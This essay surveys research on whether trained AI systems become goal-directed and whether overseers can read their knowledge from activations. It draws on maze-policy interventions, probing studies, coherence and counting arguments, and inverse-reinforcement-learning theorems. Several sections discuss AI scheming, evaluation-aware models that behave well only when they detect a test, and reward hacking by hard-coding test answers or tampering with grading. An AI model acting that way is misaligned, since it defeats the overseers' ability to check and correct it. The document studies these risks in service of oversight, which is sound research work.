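# Do trained AI systems become goal-directed, and can their knowledge be read out for oversight?

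## What it means for a trained system to have goals and knowledge

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs with layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are called weights, and a large system has billions of them. A training process sets the weights automatically, and even the developers cannot simply read the resulting system. Anyone who oversees such a system therefore needs to know whether it pursues goals and, if so, which ones. They also need to know whether people can find out what the system knows about the world, and rely on that knowledge where they cannot judge its goals.

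### How training works

Training needs a network, examples or tasks, and a score. The network produces an output. The training algorithm then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would improve or worsen the score, and shifts all the weights a little in the better direction. Repeating this step many times is called gradient descent ("descent" because the score is usually an error to reduce). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the science, describes how general-purpose AI is developed in stages. These stages mostly use two kinds of score.

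One kind of training rewards prediction. A language model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training raises the probability of the token that came next by maximising Σ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), the summed log-probability of each token given all the tokens before it. This first stage, called pre-training, runs for weeks or months over billions or trillions of examples.

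The other kind is reinforcement learning, in which the system acts and receives a reward, a number that rates how well it did. Training adjusts the system's policy, the rule by which it turns what it observes into actions or outputs. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes a policy as π(aₜ | hₜ, g), the probability of each action a, given the task g and the history h of observations and earlier actions. The aim is to find the π that maximises E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)], the expected sum of rewards r over the states s and actions a of an episode. Language models usually go through reinforcement learning after pre-training, with rewards from human preferences or from automatic checks on mathematics and code.

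Both formulas score outputs, not the computation that produces them, so weights that produce the right answer by an unexpected method score as well as weights that produce it by the expected one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the computations inside networks, gives examples. Image classifiers have identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them up. A small network learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) with a Fourier transform, a method that researchers recognised only afterwards. Gradient descent reaches some arrangements of weights more easily than others, and much of the argument about goals depends on which ones.

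### A network in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 3.5 million weights that another group had trained by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. The training mazes were randomly generated, but the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. When Mini and colleagues tested the network on mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went past the turning for the cheese and headed for the top-right corner.

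To find out why, they looked at its activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. About halfway through, this network has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids of 16×16. The researchers compared the same maze with the cheese in different places and identified by eye eleven grids whose high values moved with the cheese. Researchers more often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact, such as the cheese's position, from a network's activations.

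Testing whether a pattern in the activations matters requires an intervention, which means changing activations on purpose to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Mini and colleagues set a single activation to a high value, at a point in the grid that corresponded to an empty part of the maze, and the network often walked there. They also replaced the values in all eleven grids with values from a different maze. The most likely move at the critical junction changed in 11% of cases when the cheese lay in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it lay in a different place. So the network uses the grids' information about the cheese's position when choosing a move. Moving the real cheese steered the network more strongly than any edit, which suggests that it also tracks the cheese in other ways that the researchers did not find.

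### What a goal can be

Ask what this network's goal is and there are at least three defensible answers, because the word has three senses.

The goal may be the task that people gave the system, which here is reaching the cheese, since that earned the reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word this way when it describes AI agents (models connected to tools such as a web browser) as pursuing goals that users often specify in ordinary language. A goal in this sense is a fact about the designers or users, so even a system that fails at everything has one.

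The goal may instead be the outcome that the system's behaviour keeps steering towards. *CoinRun* (2023) distinguishes the intended objective R from the behavioural objective R′. In training, the agent behaves as if it were maximising both, but in new environments it behaves as if it were maximising only R′. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates it from plain failure because the agent remains competent. It might still avoid obstacles, for example, but navigate to the wrong place. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites an agent that competently collected keys in a new setting where most of the keys no longer had boxes to open. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that should have visited coloured spheres in a certain order kept following a companion on a wrong route,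 even while the rewards were negative.

Behaviour of this sort is goal-directed because it keeps steering towards the same outcome when circumstances change, so attributing a goal predicts it well. Goal-directedness is therefore a matter of degree, and researchers have proposed formal measures of it. The maze network falls somewhere in the middle. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes with a junction where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. Predicting that the network would always choose the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances, including the distance from the junction to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time. Assuming that the network heads for the cheese if it is near enough, and otherwise for the corner, therefore predicts its behaviour better than assuming either goal alone. Whether to call this two goals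 or one somewhat complicated habit seems to be partly a choice of words.

Finally, a goal may be an internal representation of an outcome that drives the system's choices. The eleven grids are a candidate, but marking where the cheese lies is only perception. The marker is part of a goal if the rest of the network moves towards the marked spot, and it does not always do so. The edited network sometimes went elsewhere, just as the unedited one did with real cheese. Mini and colleagues found internal machinery only for the cheese, so for the corner they had only behaviour to go on. Evidence for a goal in the behavioural sense is not yet evidence for one in the internal sense, and an overseer would need to find the internal representation to detect a goal before the system has acted on it.

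### Why goals are hard to check

In the training mazes, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" lead to nearly the same moves and rewards. A tester could run a million such mazes and learn almost nothing about which description of the system's goal is correct. Moving the cheese away from the top right would show which one is correct, but a tester has to think of trying that.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the general problem. Two hypotheses about a system's dispositions, θ and θ′, are equivalent under a set of tests if P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every dataset D the tests could produce. No analysis of the results can then distinguish them. But any set of tests is finite, and the two hypotheses may differ by any amount in situations the tests don't cover.

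Evaluation awareness makes this worse. A model has it when it represents that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions this. Santos-Grueiro models its effect on behaviour as a policy that depends on some cue correlated with the test. More tests carrying the same cue will then show the same good behaviour. To demonstrate this, he fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, which complied perfectly when prompts openly signalled an evaluation but diverged when they conveyed the same intent only implicitly.

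The result concerns what finite tests can rule out and doesn't show how often ordinary training produces the divergent kind of system. A model built to diverge shows only that such a system can exist. Santos-Grueiro also grants that behavioural tests find real failures and put bounds on behaviour in the conditions tested. That may be enough for a system whose mistakes do little harm, but it is much less reassuring where a single action outside the tested range could do great harm.

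Overseers could ask what the system knows about the consequences of an action and judge the action on that, instead of judging the system's goal.

### What it can mean to know something

Proposals along these lines, such as "microscope AI", depend on what "knows" means, and here too people confuse three senses. Information may be decodable, meaning an outside tool can recover it from the activations. The system may use the information, meaning its behaviour would change if the information changed. Or the system may be able to report the information in its outputs.

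A network does not necessarily use the information that a probe can decode from its activations. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small networks to continue strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening one. A probe could estimate from the activations how deeply nested each position was, but removing the directions in activation space that the probe relied on did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. The networks instead needed a single link through which the closing position drew information from the matching opening bracket. Blocking that link cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about 1.4. However, further interventions suggested that the networks do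 use the probe's directions to determine which positions to attend to. The networks also had only two layers, and the study did not test larger models.

Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping in activations from another image at the parts of the network that stand for the objects flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those parts, but the same swap no longer affected the answer.

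A model may also hold information that it does not report. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared what language models express with what a linear probe can recover from their activations, using about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or whom somebody married. It measured knowledge as the share of pairs, one right answer and one wrong, in which the right answer scored higher. The scores came either from the model's own output probabilities, including the probability of "True" when asked whether an answer is correct, or from the probe. The probe did better in all three models, by a relative average of 40%, though the gap ranged from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model and nobody has explained the spread. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000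 attempts.

Latent knowledge is information that a system holds and can use but does not state in its outputs. The result of Gekhman and colleagues meets part of that definition. The models hold the information and do not state it, but it was used by a probe trained on other questions with known answers, not by the models themselves.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) examines how a model reports its own state. The researchers altered a model's activations with directions representing pain, joy or the ocean, then had it choose from lettered answers. At the position where the answer appears, a classifier could tell the conditions apart through the last layer. In the Llama model, the joy and ocean answers became more likely (by 1.06 and 2.22 nats, units of log-probability), while the pain answer barely changed (−0.01). This evidence is only suggestive, because clues in the altered text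 may explain part of the shift for joy and ocean, and the researchers did not save the classifier's accuracy for pain alone at the last layer.

The most valuable knowledge for an overseer is knowledge of consequences, usually called a "world model", but the term is ambiguous. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024), a survey, divides the work on world models into internal representations of the world and predictions of its future. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) point out that either can exist without much of the other. A system may represent the present situation compactly and accurately but depict the future badly, while a video generator may produce convincing futures that mislead anyone who uses them to plan.

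Judging an action requires predicting what it would lead to. Zhu distinguishes p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), the probability of the next observation given the history and a chosen action, from p(oₜ₊₁ | o₀, …, oₜ), its probability given only the earlier observations. The second kind of predictor averages over the actions that were common in its training data, so it predicts the results of unusual actions poorly. For oversight, a world model is therefore information inside a system that allows predictions of how its environment will change, including in response to actions. The cheese grids alone are not a world model, because they show where something is but not what a move would lead to.

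Researchers disagree about whether language models acquire world models merely by learning to predict text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the view that these models store elaborate correlations without any causal model of the world, and the opposing view that predicting text well enough requires simulating the processes that produced it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

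It is easier to refute a claim about a system's goals from its behaviour than to confirm one. If the network passes up the cheese in one maze, the claim that it always goes for the cheese is false, whereas a thousand successes only rule out some of the other possible goals. Asking a system what it knows or wants shows what it can state, but whether the statement is true needs a separate check.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, although Bereska and Gavves note that a powerful probe may have learned to compute the answer itself. Probes also detect only what researchers thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that probing should only be used to generate hypotheses, which interventions then test. If an intervention changes behaviour as predicted, that is good evidence that the network uses the information, at least on the inputs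 tried. An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because a network may hold the same information in several places, as the maze network did.

All these methods are hard to check because there is no independent record of what a network knows or aims at. Researchers can get around this by training a test model to hold a particular fact or aim without revealing it, then checking whether a method finds it. This can expose a method's weaknesses, but a method that passes may still fail on knowledge that arose in ordinary training, which could take a different form.

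Unlike experiments, arguments and theorems can cover systems that do not exist yet, but only if their assumptions hold. Worst-case analysis, which looks for a conceivable system that would defeat a method, can show that the method is not guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail. Audits before release and incidents after it provide evidence about the systems people use, and incidents have the added advantage that nobody staged them. However, investigators must infer what the system was aiming at from what happened, and several explanations usually remain plausible.

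## Arguments about whether training produces goal-directed systems

Mini and colleagues had to move the cheese to find out where their maze network was heading. Other researchers have tried to predict from general principles whether training will produce systems that pursue goals, and whether those goals will be the intended ones. None of their arguments is a proof, though people have often presented the argument from coherence as one.

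### Coherence

Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. Starting with an apple, they will pay to get a cherry, then a banana, then the apple again, and end up with the same apple and three pence less. Decision theorists call this strategy dominated, because another available strategy (keeping the apple) is better in some respect the person cares about and worse in none.

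Writers on AI safety have built an argument on cases like this. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. Coherence theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as if maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will act as if maximising expected utility.

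An agent maximises expected utility if we can assign each outcome o a number u(o) such that the agent always picks the option with the highest Σ p(o)u(o), the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Writers who use this definition usually add that such an agent will look goal-directed, gather power and resources, and resist being shut down.

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects that the conclusion is empty even if it is true. For any rule for acting, we can define a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the rule picks action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. A robot whose motors twitch left, right, left and then stop would score 1 for going left at the start, 1 for going right after "left", and 1 for going left after "left, right". Its total of 3 is higher than that of any other sequence of three moves. So the robot maximises a utility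 function perfectly, although hardly anyone would say that it wants something. (If a wrong move could lengthen the episode and create more chances to score, U must also award nothing after the first departure from the rule.) Being able to fit a utility function to any behaviour in this way also makes it hard to infer a system's rewards from what it does.

Thornley disputes the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit some expected-utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms, but neither their theorem nor the similar ones by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey is about dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, which is much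 of what the argument needs to establish.

Thornley thinks completeness is the axiom that matters most. It requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A small improvement to one option is enough to end indifference, so someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot has a dollar added. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Completeness rules out this kind of lack of preference, which is called a preferential gap.

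A trader might exploit an agent with such a gap by getting it to swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, which leaves it a dollar worse off. The agent can avoid this by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Thornley shows that this policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. An agent can therefore avoid all losses of this kind without a utility function.

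Shah's claim that every agent has a utility function is compatible with Thornley's claim that some have none, because the two define outcomes differently. Shah's function ranks whole histories, down to each twitch, whereas Thornley's agent ranks things like eggs and albums. The conclusion of the coherence argument is therefore trivial if outcomes are whole histories. If outcomes are ordinary states of the world, the conclusion is interesting, but the theorems do not establish it.

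Some arguments still support a link between coherence and goal-directedness. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that Shah's argument is technically sound, but argues that it misses a connection. Systems tend to seem goal-directed when a utility function is a useful model of them. The twitching robot's utility function is not useful in this sense, because writing it down requires already knowing every move the robot makes. Grace (2021) defends a weaker claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Her organisation, AI Impacts, accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour and asks instead how an entity would change as it became more coherent. An agent that stops undoing its own work will usually look more goal-directed than before, even if logic doesn't require it.

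Training is the obvious source of pressure toward goal-directed behavior. If a developer grades a system on the results of long tasks, a system that runs in circles will score badly, and so will one that acts on a utility function that rewards twitches. I think this is the best version of the coherence argument, but it depends mainly on what developers reward and how networks respond, which no theorem about preferences can establish.

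It also does not settle how far the pressure goes. In *Foom and doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) attributes much of the pessimism of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, to his expecting superintelligent AI to care only about outcomes by default. A commenter doubts that Yudkowsky's view is that strong and suggests that he might accept "impure consequentialism", in which a system cares about outcomes and other things too. The difference matters for oversight because a system that also cares about following instructions might accept a shutdown even if it prevents the outcome the system cares about.

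### Learned optimisation

Coherence describes only how a system behaves. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues considered how a system produces its behaviour. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A chess program that compares possible moves is an optimiser, while a table of stored replies is not, even if both play the same move.

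They argue that training might produce optimisers largely because learning one general search procedure can take less tuning than learning a separate response to each situation. Suppose training can do a fixed amount of tuning, P. It uses x on a general search procedure and divides the rest among N kinds of situation, so that each situation benefits by f(x) + (P − x)/N, where f(x) is the contribution of search. If search has diminishing returns, the best x is where f′(x) = 1/N, and it rises with N. For example, a network that sees only ten mazes can memorise ten routes, but one that must handle millions is better off learning how to search for a route. A preference for compact solutions also favours search, while tight limits on computing time favour stored heuristics, which run quickly.

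If training does produce a system that searches, it does not directly set what the system searches for. An unintended objective that agrees with the intended one on the training tasks earns the same score, and it may have an advantage if it is simpler to represent or quicker to compute, as "top right" is compared with "wherever the cheese is". Hubinger and colleagues also describe a more worrying possibility, in which a system understands that it is in training and behaves well so that training will not change its objective.

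The argument therefore shows that a system could be good at getting what it searches for while searching for the wrong thing. How likely this is depends on whether real networks divide neatly into an objective and a separate process that pursues it. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that they do. They quote Beren Millidge's point that full separation is inefficient, because the network has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal in case another goal needs it. Training a whole network end to end for a task usually works better than assembling it from reusable modules.

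They also argue that an inner objective need not become the goal of the whole system. For example, a hospital planner might ask a language model for N possible plans, use a classifier to estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and pick the plan with the lowest estimate. Increasing N yields plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than a cunning scheme to abolish lawsuits.

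This is a good warning against reading too much into the word "objective", but I am less sure how far it generalises. The planner fails harmlessly because its classifier has learned only the surface features of past plans. A system that scored plans with an accurate model of their consequences would be less prone to this failure. Belrose and Pope concede that real inner optimisers probably wouldn't work by one step of random search, although they expect the core dynamics to be similar.

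### What reward does

Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward, from which it is easy to infer that the trained system wants reward. The inference skips a step. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the weights θ change after each action by

θ ← θ + α R ∇ log π(a | h),

where α is a small step size, R is the reward that followed, and the last term is the direction that makes action a more probable after history h. Reward enters as a multiplier that sets how strongly the update favours what the system just did. Nothing in the formula requires the system to observe R or represent it, let alone value it.

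One argument holds that a trained system will tend to value things connected with its task more than reward itself, because reward strengthens the computations that lead to it, and these mostly concern the task. For example, a trainer might press a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active just before each press recognise rubbish and move the arm, so the updates strengthen these. If the robot later learns what the button does, it will have no history of acting for the sake of the button. It may even have a reason not to press the button, since doing so would gradually turn it into something that cares about buttons instead of rubbish.

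Training selects for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for whatever reliably comes with high reward. If the object an agent is rewarded for reaching is the only red one in every training room, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, people use contraception even though evolution selected humans for spreading their genes.

A harder objection to answer is that language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning starts. A network that starts from random weights has no such concept to reinforce, but a language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and AI systems that game them. It can reason about what the grader will reward in its first episode, and training will strengthen that reasoning if it leads to higher reward. Proponents of the reward argument have conceded this and now think reward-seeking is more likely than they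 did in 2022. Their argument was also limited to methods like the one above. If designers build a system that predicts its own future reward and picks the action with the highest prediction, reward is its target by design.

Observing "reward hacking" does not by itself show that a system values reward. A coding model that passes tests in an unintended way, by writing the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem, may value the reward, or training may have strengthened a habit of getting tests to pass by any means. Written reasoning that mentions reward is also ambiguous, since "reward" may be shorthand for doing well. To distinguish the two explanations, a tester would have to make the model choose between getting the reward without completing the task and completing the task without getting the reward. Both kinds of system produce bad code, but one that values reward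 itself has an additional motive to tamper with the grading.

### Counting the possible goals

Even if training doesn't make systems want reward, perhaps it makes them want something else and hide it. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines this possibility. A schemer, in his sense, behaves well in training as a means to some further goal that extends beyond the training episode. The strict counting argument, which he discusses but does not find the most compelling, goes like this:

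1. To earn high reward, a system that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well for now.
3. So there are more schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward, and, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

Belrose and Pope respond with a parody of the counting argument, in which a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 different functions fit all the examples, and almost all of them give nonsense on other pairs. The counting argument therefore predicts that the network will memorise the examples and fail elsewhere. In fact such networks generalise, and not because training cannot reach bad networks. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately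 trained classifiers that were nearly perfect on training data and no better than chance on new data. These classifiers lay close to the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5% on new data.

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. Choosing the chord's two endpoints at random gives 1/3, choosing a random point along a radius as its midpoint gives 1/2, and choosing a random midpoint inside the circle gives 1/4. A "random goal" is similarly ill-defined until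 someone specifies how training picks one.

The natural way to repair the counting argument is to weight the possible goals. If w(g) is how strongly training favours goal g, the probability of scheming is proportional to Σ w(g) over all the goals that lead to it. A single honest goal with weight 10,000 is then more likely than a thousand hidden goals with weight 1 combined. In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger and Steven Byrnes argue that a properly weighted count never predicted that networks would fail to generalise. Simple functions correspond to many more settings of a network's parameters than complicated ones, so a count of settings favours them. I think this shows that the parody doesn't refute every counting argument. But it also means that the conclusion depends mostly on the values of w(g), which nobody knows.

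Results from small networks seem encouraging. In the CoinRun experiment, moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training levels was enough to correct the agent's goal, even though countless stranger goals also fitted those levels. Byrnes replies that CoinRun agents cannot scheme. He argues that once a system can recognise training and behave as training rewards, every goal fits every training example, so adding examples no longer rules any out. He agrees that if this kind of strategic deception is ruled out for other reasons, counting arguments provide negligible evidence for doom.

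Carlsmith puts more trust in a "hazy" version of the counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a reason to think training would avoid them all. Belrose and Pope reply that people once thought the same way about overfitting and were wrong. Defenders answer that one wrong guess doesn't make a method of guessing unreasonable. If a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants and one Indian restaurant, and all you know is that Bob ate out, the sensible guess is that he ate Chinese food. That guess is still sensible if the same method failed last week, when you guessed that Bob had gone to one of the town's many cinemas and he had played golf instead.

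Direct evidence about what training favours would be more useful than either analogy, and Belrose and Pope offer some. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle cue. Networks also behave like collections of shallower networks, which are poorly suited to long chains of if-then reasoning. From arguments like these, they estimate the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. The argument about shallowness is weaker now, because current models write out long chains of reasoning and read them back, which gives them many more steps than one pass through the network. The argument about abrupt changes is still somewhat persuasive, though models already respond very differently when "not" is added to a request.

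I think counting arguments cannot support either a high probability of scheming or the 0.1% figure. They support a weaker claim, close to what Santos-Grueiro proved about finite tests, that good behaviour in training is weak evidence about the goals of a system capable of behaving well for the wrong reasons.

### Predictors and the characters they produce

A language model that has only been pre-trained may not have goals of its own. Given the first half of a chess game between two beginners, it should continue with a beginner's move, because that is the most likely continuation, even if its weights hold enough information to find a better one. During pre-training the rest of the text is already fixed, so training does not reward the model for trying to steer it. The argument is that a system trained only to predict has no preference about what happens next. It can represent a character who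 wants to win, and produce that character's moves, without wanting to win itself.

Belrose and Pope take a related view of AI systems in general, including those trained by reinforcement learning. They hold that attributing a goal to a system only classifies its behaviour, and that there is no more definite fact underneath. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog aims at flies or at little black dots, given that either aim would have fed its ancestors equally well. Belrose and Pope think there is no precise answer and that none is needed. If training data illustrate the pursuit of some goal, a model that imitates the data well will act as though it had a similar goal. An overseer also wants to know which of many conflicting patterns a model will follow in unfamiliar situations, and Belrose and Pope leave that open.

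The distinction between a model and its characters is also less reassuring once the model can act. If a language model connected to a bank account acts as a determined thief would, the owner loses the money whether the thief was the model or only a character. The distinction does affect persistence, because a character should vanish when the prompt changes, while a goal belonging to the model should reappear under many different prompts.

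Reinforcement learning on long tasks could turn one into the other. The model's own actions now determine what it sees next, and a reward at the end strengthens choices made many steps earlier, so steering the future pays. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the pre-trained model, and Belrose and Pope point out that the result resembles Bayesian updating, with the pre-trained model as the prior and reward as the evidence. If π₀ is the pre-trained policy, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal outcome is

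π(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β).

Suppose the pre-trained model would produce a ruthless plan once in a thousand attempts, and that this plan earns a reward of 1 while every other output earns 0. The trained model would produce the plan about 3 times in a thousand with β = 1, and about 96% of the time with β = 0.1. The claim that the trained model is still mostly imitating people can therefore be true at one value of β and badly misleading at another.

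Researchers disagree about which description fits current models. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* discusses reinforcement learning after pre-training as a "thin layer" of consequentialism. It also covers Byrnes's expectation that superintelligence will be ruthless, which he connects with a different, more brain-like kind of AI. The interviewer sought him out after finding Claude Code, a coding agent, surprisingly capable and still friendly. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by contrast, have argued that even methods resembling today's would produce AIs with alien preferences. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) objects that they support this claim with an analogy to evolution and offer no theory that data could refute.

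### Where the predictions differ

That complaint is fair for some claims about superintelligence, but the arguments lead to different predictions about systems that people can build and examine now. If Hubinger and colleagues are right about when training favors search, training on a wider range of tasks should make networks rely more on internal search, and researchers should be able to find the objective and redirect the system by editing it. If Millidge is right that keeping objectives separate from the rest of a system is inefficient, researchers should mostly find heuristics tied to particular situations, and editing one should leave the others unchanged.

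The reward argument implies that systems trained in the ordinary way will usually prefer finishing a task to receiving the reward without finishing it. Its proponents say a system would be evidence against the argument if, without instructions or demonstrations to do so, it chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and tried to influence the reward signal itself. Hard-coding answers to a test would not count as such evidence.

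Researchers could test whether models trained to predict text develop their own goals by varying the amount of reinforcement learning they receive. If the models only play characters, their apparent goals should depend on the prompt, however long this training lasts. If training on long tasks gives them goals of their own, the same goals should appear increasingly often under unrelated prompts, including prompts that set up a character with different goals.

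Scheming is the hardest case because a competent schemer behaves like an honest system whenever it expects to be checked. Belrose and Pope would expect a few well-chosen training examples to keep correcting bad goals as systems become more capable, as such examples did in CoinRun. If Byrnes is right, these corrections should stop working at about the time systems can tell that they are in training, but behaviour in training should look just as good afterwards as before.

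## Theorems about what an agent's behaviour reveals

Coherence theorems start from an agent's preferences, while another family of theorems starts from what an agent does and how well it does it. These theorems relate an environment (the rules by which actions change the state of the world), a goal and a policy. Given any two, one can try to derive the third. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from an environment and a policy. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers the remaining case, deriving the environment from a policy and its goals.

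Mathematically, an agent's knowledge turns out to be easier to recover than its goals.

### Why behaviour does not determine a reward

An observer who knows a maze perfectly and watches an agent that always acts optimally in it still cannot work out the agent's reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives two reasons. First, if every action earned the same reward, all behaviour would be optimal, so a constant reward fits anything the agent does (much as Shah's utility function fits the twitching robot). Second, doubling every reward leaves the best actions unchanged. In general, infinitely many reward functions can fit one policy.

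Some of the other reward functions are less obviously trivial. Suppose an agent's discount factor, γ, is 0.9, meaning that it values a reward one step later at 0.9 of its value now. Add a penalty of 4.5 for stepping onto a certain square and a reward of 5 for the following move. When the agent steps onto the square, the later reward is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the two changes cancel and the best route stays the same. An observer who sees the agent cross the square cannot tell whether stepping onto it carries a penalty. More generally, we can assign any number V(s) to each state s and add V(s) − γV(s′) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over any endless route from the starting state s₀, these additions are worth V(s₀) in total.

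More varied observations can remove most of this ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that earn a bonus for acting somewhat randomly, so they take better actions more often instead of always taking the best one. How often they take each action then shows how much better it is than the others. If observers see such behaviour for the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, they can recover the reward up to a constant. Either kind of variation would reveal the toll. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would value the refund at only 2.5 and would avoid the square. If the toll applied to the move "north from here", an agent in a maze where that move leads somewhere else would pay the toll and get no refund. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in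 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked condition for when a given set of agents or environments is enough.

These conditions are hard to meet with a trained network. A tester can change the environment, as Mini and colleagues did by moving the cheese, but cannot be sure that the network still acts optimally there. The tester also has no simple way to reset the network's discount factor.

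Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups together reward functions that produce the same data, so no learning method can tell the members of a group apart. If someone only wants to compute a good policy, any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one is enough. But an overseer usually wants to know what a system will do in a new environment, where two rewards from the same group may make different actions optimal.

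### Recovering a world model from choices

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without internal representations of it. Richens and colleagues asked whether an agent could be competent at a wide range of tasks without learning how its environment works.

The environments have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. When it takes action a in state s, it reaches state s′ with a fixed probability P. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities with bounded error.

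A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, on the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and a larger goal can consist of several alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to carry out every step of a repair or to find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth n is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. A goal-conditioned agent is a policy that takes such a goal as an input.

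The agent can be imperfect. It has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

The theorem states that the policy of any such agent, for n > 1, determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

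|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training, and it doesn't require the agent to satisfy axioms of rational preference. The older good regulator theorem is often cited for a similar conclusion, but Richens and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy counts as a model under that theorem, even one that takes the same action in every state.

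The proof is a procedure for extracting the estimate. To estimate P for a particular s, a and s′, it sets the agent a goal that works like a bet. The agent must return to s and take action a N times. It wins if its first action is a and at most k of the N tries land in s′, or if its first action is some other action b and more than k of them do. The agent cannot influence how a try turns out, so its first action shows which result is more likely.

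Suppose that N = 25 and P = 0.3. The number of tries that land in s′ follows a binomial distribution, with a 34% chance of at most 6 and a 51% chance of at most 7. An optimal agent bets on "more than k" for every k up to 6, and on "at most k" from 7 onwards. An observer who checks each k in order will see the switch at 7 and estimate P as 7/25 = 0.28.

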